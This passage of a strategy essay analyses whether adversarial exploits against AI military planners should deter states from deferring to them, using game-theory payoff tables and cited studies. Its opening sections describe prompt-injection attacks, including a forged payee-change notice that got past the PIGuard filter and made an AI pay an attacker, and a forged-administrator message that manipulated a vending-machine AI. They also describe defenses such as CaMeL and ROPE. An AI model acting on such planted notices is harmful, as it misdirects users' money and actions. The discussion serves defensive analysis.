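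The filters look for text that reads like an instruction, so the attacker learned not to phrase its text as an instruction. In one test, a user asked the AI to pay a bill. The fixed attack inserted a message telling the AI to send money elsewhere, and the PIGuard filter removed most of it. The adapting attacker instead wrote a notice that the payee's account had changed. PIGuard let it through, and the AI paid the attacker. An enemy might fool a military AI planner in the same way with a false notice that a supply depot had moved.

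Newer models were harder to fool, but filtering could still reduce their usefulness too much for the protection it gave. With PIGuard, the share of ordinary tasks DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The adapting attacker still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attack did with no defense.

Defenses that limit what outside data can make the AI do held up better. CaMeL, for example, uses one model to write a program from the user's request alone and a second model, which can't take actions, to read untrusted documents. ROPE traces where sensitive details, such as an account number, came from and blocks the action if the source is untrusted. Rewording the attack doesn't help against either system if its rules are right.

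These limits can also make the AI less useful. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defense. DRIFT lowered the completion rate by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent, which restricts the tools an AI may use, lowered it by at most 7 points in the main tests, but both models completed fewer than 7% of a second set of more open-ended tasks when using it. ROPE did comparatively well on both sets. Some of the researchers who designed ROPE also worked on AutoDojo, so a test by another team would be useful.

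The attacks worked best when users let the documents determine what the model did. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the adapting attacker succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified everything, but in 54.2% (13 of 24) where the user made a request such as "do all the tasks on my list." The second sample is small, but the result is worrying for strategic planning because a commander who asks what to do about the latest reports is making this kind of request.

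Limiting the actions a planner can take would only partly protect it. The limits could stop a planted document from making it send messages or move units without approval. But the planner has to let reports influence its recommendations to be useful. If it receives a false report that the southern pass is empty, it can obey every security rule and still recommend sending troops there. A commander who fully defers to the planner would then order the move, which the planner could not have ordered without approval.

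The two studies are less contradictory than they seem, because in each the side that had the last chance to learn did better. OpenAI's defender had trained on the attacker's methods before the test, while AutoDojo's attacker could keep adapting to a fixed defense. In a war, the attacker chooses when to strike, but the defender can secretly update its planner the night before.

### Secret attacks that can't be tested in advance

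AutoDojo's attacker needed little feedback. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 26.0% of the time after two rounds and 30.8% after twelve. But a country planning to attack a classified AI planner may get no feedback before the war. Testing the method on the real planner could reveal the method to the rival, who could then fix the weakness.

Practicing on a copy of an AI system can be enough preparation to manipulate the real one. OpenAI asked GPT-Red to attack an AI that ran a real vending machine business in its office. GPT-Red practiced in a simulation, then sent the live system a message with forged details that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals, including reducing the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and canceling another customer's order. But GPT-Red had a description of the system, and the vending machine's AI took messages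 from customers. An enemy would rarely have either advantage against a classified planner. Attacks that an early version of GPT-Red developed for one of nine models also didn't always work on the other eight.

An attacker can compensate by preparing several attacks. If each of four has an independent 30% chance of working, there is a 76% chance that at least one will. That is just above the 75% the attacker needed in the two-pass game when failure left it much worse off. This may be the best argument for attacking data, algorithms and computing power together. But the attacks might not be independent, since one update or a disconnected network could stop several. The calculation also assumes that a single success is enough to win.

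Crude attacks are easier to rely on than subtle ones. A country can test a jammer on its own radios, and a missile that destroys a data center works whatever model the center runs. An enemy unsure of its subtler methods could base its plan on cutting the planner's communications links and treat any successful deception as a bonus. Rehearsed fallback procedures are the best protection against such attacks, so a military whose officers can no longer plan without AI would be an especially attractive target.

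The defender's main advantage is that it can test and change its own planner at any time. If each monthly update has a 10% chance of disabling a particular hidden attack, the attack has a 28% chance of still working after a year (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). But the defender doesn't know which attacks it has disabled, and some weaknesses last much longer, as KataGo's did.

During a war, an obvious attack on the planner may work only once, because the defender will investigate and repair it, but a subtle attack can work repeatedly if every failure looks like an ordinary mistake. The attacker therefore probably has the advantage in the first days, when the defender hasn't seen its methods, and loses some of it as the defender finds out what went wrong. The defender will find out faster if it keeps records of the planner's inputs and recommendations and has people who can spot a pattern in the planner's errors.

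Before a war, the same uncertainty could either prevent an attack or encourage one. Kunertova's advice to "deter by ambiguity" assumes that a rival that can't tell whether its attack would work will hold back. A cautious government might hold back, but one that had seen its attack succeed in a hundred simulations could start a war expecting the other side's planner to fail.

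## Whether exploitability weakens the case for deferring

In the earlier two-state game, deferring to an AI planner is the dominant strategy because the advantage it brings (*a* = 4) exceeds the danger it creates for the deferring state (*c* = 3). The rival does not try to exploit the planner in that game. Suppose instead that it does, and that its attempts, including failed ones, reduce the deferring state's payoff by an average of *e* = 2. Whether this ends the race depends partly on who can exploit a planner.

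### The game with exploitation

Suppose any rival can exploit a deferring state and gains whatever that state loses. A state that defers alone then gets 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, and its rival gets −4 − 3 + 2 = −5. If both defer, each loses 2 to the other and gains 2 back, so both still get −6. Retaining human judgment is now better by 1 whether the rival also retains it (0 against −1) or defers (−5 against −6). More generally, deferring changes a state's payoff by *a* − *c* − *e*, so retaining judgment is the dominant strategy whenever *e* > *a* − *c*. Both states then get 0, and neither needs a treaty or inspectors to keep the other from deferring.

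The result changes if only a state that itself defers can exploit a rival's planner, perhaps because human staffs are too slow to use the weaknesses they find. A state that defers alone then can't be exploited by its rival and gets 1, as in the original game. If both defer, each state's gains and losses from exploitation cancel, and each gets −6. Deferring is therefore dominant again, as it would be if the planners had no weaknesses.

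Suppose that only deferring states can exploit each other, but they gain nothing by doing so. They might, for example, wreck each other's supply plans and prolong the war without either getting closer to winning. If both defer, each gets −6 − 2 = −8, which is worse than the −7 a state gets by retaining judgment against a deferring rival. Each state wants to defer only if the other doesn't.

| A state's payoff when | Original game | Any rival can exploit | Only a deferring rival can, and it gains | Only a deferring rival can, and it gains nothing |
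|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both retain judgment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It defers alone | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| It retains, the rival defers | −7 | −5 | −7 | −7 |
| Both defer | −6 | −6 | −6 | −8 |

The game in the last column is called Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Cobben and colleagues match it to brinkmanship. The state that commits to deferring first does best, so a government might publicly disband its human planning staff to convince its rival that it will never return to human planning. If neither state can commit, there is an equilibrium in which each defers with probability (*a* − *c*)/*e* = 50%. Both then defer a quarter of the time, and each has an expected payoff of −3.5.

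### Whether exploiting a planner requires deferring to one

Real rivalries probably fall between the second and third columns. Suppose that a rival that retains human judgment can do only a fraction *r* of the damage that a deferring rival could, and that exploiters gain what their victims lose. Deferring then changes a state's payoff by *a* − *c* − *re*, whether or not its rival defers. Against a deferring rival, the state loses the full *e*, but it also becomes a better exploiter and gains an extra (1 − *r*)*e*, so its net loss from exploitation is still *re*. With the numbers above, retaining judgment is dominant if *r* is more than one half.

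For an attack prepared in peacetime, *r* is probably well above that. A military can use AI to search for weaknesses without deferring to it. Its staff could have software attack a surrogate of the enemy's planner for a year, then have officers choose which of the resulting tricks to use. Pelrine beat top Go programs by hand after learning the ring trick from another program, and Egypt fooled Israeli intelligence in 1973 without AI.

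Later in a war, *r* might be lower. Once the enemy updates its planner, the attacker has to find new weaknesses and use them before the next update. A military that lets its AI revise the attack without waiting for approval could have an advantage. Exploitability may therefore be a stronger reason not to defer before a war and in its first days than later on.

### How far hardening would have to go

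In this example, a military would only have to halve *e* to make deferring attractive again. Suppose a successful exploit causes a loss of 5 and the enemy succeeds 40% of the time, so *e* = 2. Reducing the enemy's success rate to below 20% would be enough. OpenAI achieved a far larger reduction against one known kind of attack, but in Go, newly trained attackers beat every hardened program.

Hardening can also make the planner's ordinary plans worse. If it lowered *a* from 4 to 3.5, deferring would be worthwhile only if *e* fell below 0.5, and the enemy's success rate would have to fall below 10%.

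*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models competition between cyber attackers and defenders, gives a reason to think that today's measurements of *e* are too low. In the model, each unit of defensive AI becomes less effective as the attacker's AI adapts to it. Spending more on defensive AI increases this loss, because the attacker has more defensive AI to undermine. When AI was expensive to adopt, attackers preferred conventional methods until defenders had deployed enough AI to make attacking with AI worthwhile. Now that adoption costs almost nothing, attackers use AI however much defenders have deployed.

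Few enemies would spend years working out how to fool an AI planner that commanders mostly ignore. If a military tests its planner before deferring to it and finds that nobody has managed to exploit it, that may be because nobody has yet had much reason to try.

### Weaknesses that leaders can't see

Leaders must rely on an estimate of *e*, and even a careful estimate can lead them to the wrong choice. Suppose both governments think there is a 60% chance that their planners have no usable weakness and a 40% chance that *e* is 2. The expected loss is 0.8, less than the 1 that would make retaining judgment worthwhile, so both defer. If the weaknesses do exist and any rival can exploit them, both governments get −6. If they had known, they would have retained judgment and got 0.

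A state that retains judgment would have trouble persuading a deferring rival to stop, even when it would benefit from doing so. In the version where any rival can exploit, it gets −5 against a deferring rival and 0 against one that also retains judgment, so it would gain 5 by talking its rival out of deferring. But if it demonstrates a weakness, the rival can repair it and go on deferring. If it only claims to have found one, the rival has little reason to believe the claim, because a state that had found nothing would say the same. If exploits are much more damaging, with *e* above *a* + *c* = 7, the state does better when its rival defers, so it wouldn't want to give a warning.

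*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models a similar problem in which two competitors, such as companies developing self-driving cars, can each pay to investigate in secret whether a technology works before making an irreversible move. Moving first is an advantage, and neither competitor learns from the other's research. If one of two militaries discovered that its planner was dangerously easy to fool and quietly stopped deferring to it, the other would see the same signed orders as before. The second military might then keep deferring because it feared a rival that had already stopped.

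Openness could help, since *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports that the risk in a technology race generally falls when competitors' capabilities become public. The exception is a fierce race in which cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory. A government might see deference that way if it expected the side with the better planner to win a war. Militaries would also hesitate to publish detailed test results, because a list of a planner's failures would help attackers too.

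Leaders may overestimate *a* as well. In one future Kunertova describes for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, AI gives militaries no decisive advantage, but hype and the fear of missing out make countries race for "phantom AI advantages" anyway. Officials boast of breakthroughs, and leaders push autonomous prototypes forward before anyone has finished evaluating their safety. Nuclear powers start to believe that routine exercises are cover for a surprise attack.

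In the game, this would mean that leaders believe *a* is 4 when it is really 2, too little to justify deferring even to a planner that nobody could exploit. They might never discover the mistake, because when both sides defer, the advantages cancel and each side gets −6 whatever *a* is. Kunertova thinks another future is more plausible, in which AI gives real advantages to states that integrate it well without making their rivals feel more threatened. But an illusory race can occur as long as leaders believe in the advantage, and there are few chances in peacetime to prove them wrong.

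### Why militaries might hold back

One reason to expect exploitability to restrain deference is that militaries want their systems to work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay mainly about nuclear weapons, argues that a system with serious safety flaws by definition doesn't work well, and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. In the US military, the fear that nobody can fully validate critical systems containing AI is already a key obstacle to adopting them.

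The essay predicts that people will trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after accidents and disappointments, and finally about the right amount. Too little trust can leave a military with worse weapons, as when leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. The danger is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy an algorithm that still has large safety problems.

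This is convincing for faults that appear in ordinary use. If a planner regularly sends fuel to the wrong port, officers will notice and trust it less. But a weakness that only an enemy would trigger might not appear in ten years of exercises. A military could therefore reach the last stage with an accurate view of how reliable the planner normally is and still badly underestimate *e*.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related argument about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A country that lost control of it would endanger itself as well as its rivals, so self-interest could be enough to make countries pause. Its model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Exploitability may be an easier argument to make to generals, because those who don't believe that AI could escape human control may readily believe that an enemy could trick it.

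### Data and judgment as targets

Others expect exploitability to change what militaries compete over. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that as AI makes prediction cheaper, good data and human judgment become more valuable. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), they compare this to cheaper bread increasing the demand for butter. They define prediction as filling in missing information and judgment as deciding what outcomes are worth. An AI might predict that destroying a bridge would delay the enemy by two days and cut off a town's food supply, but someone would still have to decide whether the delay justifies cutting off the food.

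They sort military tasks by how much data is available and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | Humans and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | Humans have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Full deference at the strategic level would put AI in charge of the decisions for which Goldfarb and Lindsay think it is least suitable. They also predict that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem." The enemy might use new tactics, poison the data, or respond to more efficient targeting by presenting targets that are more controversial to attack.

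A military that keeps humans in charge can still be exploited, because their judgment becomes a target too. An enemy could spread disinformation, turn allies against each other or stir up moral controversy at home. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect wars to become longer and less decisive as a result.

The game above leaves this out because it counts weaknesses only for deferring states. If a state that retains human judgment loses *h* to such attacks, and a state that defers doesn't, retaining judgment is dominant only when *e* − *h* > *a* − *c*. With *e* = 2 and *h* = 1.5, deferring is again the better choice. In practice, an enemy could still try to influence a deferring state's voters and allies, so the difference in losses may be smaller.

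### Replies to Goldfarb and Lindsay

Some later work supports them. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that commercial AI succeeds partly because of favorable institutions that may not exist in war. Brenner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) predicts that AI will improve strategic planning but not end strategic surprise, partly because of corrupted data and spoofing. According to a summary published by CSIS, a *Defence Studies* article is more pessimistic and argues that AI can't even reliably complement human commanders.

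But Goldfarb's own economic research leaves more room for automation. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found that prediction and judgment complement each other only as long as judgment isn't too difficult. In complex environments, how better prediction affects the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether it lets people automate the decision. A very good AI planner could therefore make human judgment less important.

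The 2020 essay's view of AI is also out of date. It treats machine learning as a way of making predictions from large amounts of relevant data, and says that machines don't understand why their predictions matter. Current models can work out the aim of an unfamiliar game from a few moves and discuss at length which outcomes a government should want, so a shortage of data on past wars is now a weaker reason to keep them away from strategy. The argument about adversaries still holds, because a more capable planner gives the enemy an even stronger reason to change the problem.

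Human judgment could also remain part of the process but lose its effect. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that the judgment people exercise when they develop and test a system may not be enough, because at some distance from the outcome it no longer serves its main purposes, such as safety and assigning responsibility. A military could have people work for years on its planner's objectives and still have nobody who would stop a bad order.

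The value of human judgment also doesn't guarantee that militaries will keep it. Goldfarb and Lindsay give good reasons why full deference would be unwise, but in the original game both states defer even though both would be better off if neither did.

### Whether restraint can last without counter-AI

States' restraint in deferring to AI planners may depend on continued competition in counter-AI. When any rival can exploit a planner, states retain judgment because they expect to lose at least 1 from exploitation. If nobody defers, exploits have few targets, and finance ministries will ask why they are paying for them. If states then stop looking for exploits, *e* falls and deferring becomes attractive again.

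Two restrained rivals would therefore probably keep attacking each other's systems, or at least preparing to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that this kind of conflict could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect if AI's offensive cyber abilities, including its ability to attack other AI systems, grow faster than defenses. The tools used in these attacks could also work against hospitals and power companies that use similar models. The rivals' outcome would still be much better than −6, but slightly worse than the 0 that the game gives to two states that retain judgment.

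### As planners improve

Exploitability could also be a temporary obstacle. The advantage *a* depends on how much better the planner is than the human staff, so it should grow as AI improves. If *a* rose to 8, the loss from exploitation would have to be more than 5 to keep states from deferring.

The loss from exploitation would probably grow as well, because the enemy would be spoiling better plans. In the original numbers, exploitation removes half the advantage. If it always does, deferring is worthwhile once *a*/2 > *c*, or once *a* passes 6. Exploitability would then only delay the race. To prevent the race permanently, exploitation would have to remove at least as much as the planner adds.

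That is possible, because a single disastrous plan can lose more than many good ones gain. AI progress also helps the side looking for weaknesses. The Go experiments can't show which side would improve faster in war, so it would be a mistake to assume that *e* will shrink to nothing or that it will keep pace with *a*.

### Deferring on some decisions

A planner with a known weakness can still be valuable if commanders don't always follow it. In *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, Lohn (2026) gives one player of rock-paper-scissors an extra move, Dynamite, which beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. If both sides play optimally, the extra move raises that player's chance of winning only from 50% to 55.6%.

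The player should throw Dynamite a third of the time. The threat of Dynamite leads the opponent to throw scissors more often, and the player exploits this by throwing rock in four rounds out of nine. A player who always threw Dynamite would lose every round to an opponent who had noticed.

Dynamite helps even less in larger versions of the game. If it fails to beat seven of the opponent's moves, the player's chance of winning is about 50.7% by Lohn's formulas, and the best strategy uses Dynamite only 5% of the time. Making Dynamite beat more moves eventually adds nothing, but reducing the number it fails to beat keeps adding value. For a military, this suggests that fixing a planner's weaknesses could be worth more than making it better at what it already does well. The percentages don't carry over to war, because a planner can choose among many plans and isn't a single move like Dynamite.

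The two-state game can include partial deference. Let *d* be the share of decisions that a state leaves to its planner, and suppose that any rival can exploit it. The advantage and the danger grow in proportion to *d*, while the loss from exploitation is *ed*², because when a planner decides more, rivals have more reason to target it and can use it to predict more of the state's orders. A state's own choice then adds (*a* − *c*)*d* − *ed*² = *d* − 2*d*² to its payoff. This is highest at *d* = 0.25, where it is 0.125, compared with 0 for no deference and −1 for full deference.

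Deferring on a quarter of decisions is therefore the dominant strategy. But if both states do it, their advantages and exploits cancel, the dangers remain, and each gets −1.5. The race is smaller but still leaves both worse off than if neither had deferred. This result assumes that the loss grows with the square of *d*. If the loss grew only in proportion to *d*, each state would do best not to defer.

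How exploitable a military becomes also depends on which decisions it hands over. Goldfarb and Lindsay's table suggests that logistics is a good candidate, since its goals are clear and most of its data comes from the military's own depots. But an army can attack only where it has sent fuel and ammunition, so an enemy that could predict the supply plan might work out where the attack would come without predicting any other decisions.

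### Caution in a crisis, or a reason to strike first

Uncertainty about an exploit can hold back the defender as well as the attacker. A government that suspects its planner has been compromised by an enemy has a good reason to avoid testing that suspicion in battle.

But exploits expire, which can create pressure to use them early. Suppose a government has an 80% chance of winning a war if its exploit works and 40% if it doesn't. In the earlier example, monthly updates left an exploit with a 28% chance of still working after a year. By then, the government's chance of winning would have fallen to about 51% (0.28 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.4). If it believes war is coming anyway, it will want to fight now. If it thinks it can avoid the war, the pressure is much weaker, because striking would make the war certain.

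Secret exploits could also make both sides too confident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised it. Two sides could then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

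Suppose two states are disputing a province, and war would cost each state 10% of the province's value. If each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, it would accept any deal that gave it at least 40% of the province, so an even split would satisfy both. But if each has an exploit that the other doesn't know about, each might put its chances at 70% and insist on at least 60%, and no division can give both that much. They could correct the mistake by revealing their exploits, but an exploit is of little use once the other side knows about it.

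A malfunction could also start a crisis if a planner fails while two armies face each other and its owners mistake the fault for the start of an attack. Participants in Kunertova's workshop saw some grounds for calm, because they thought that physical damage, casualties and the choice of target would determine how states respond, and that nearby enemy troops would still seem more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. Kunertova recommends that NATO agree in advance on what would trigger a response and who may order it, so that a fast-moving crisis doesn't paralyze the alliance. But an enemy that learned those triggers could keep its actions just short of them, and a third party could set them off on purpose.

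Nuclear weapons limit the temptation to strike first, because an exploit that wins a conventional campaign doesn't stop the losing side from retaliating with them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI, while more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking the other over seemingly harmless AI research, but think either might risk nuclear war to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

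The same essay on strategic stability proposes an agreement modeled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which countries would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. This could help a government persuade its rival that a malfunction was an accident. It would help less with hidden exploits, because a government can't prove it doesn't have one.
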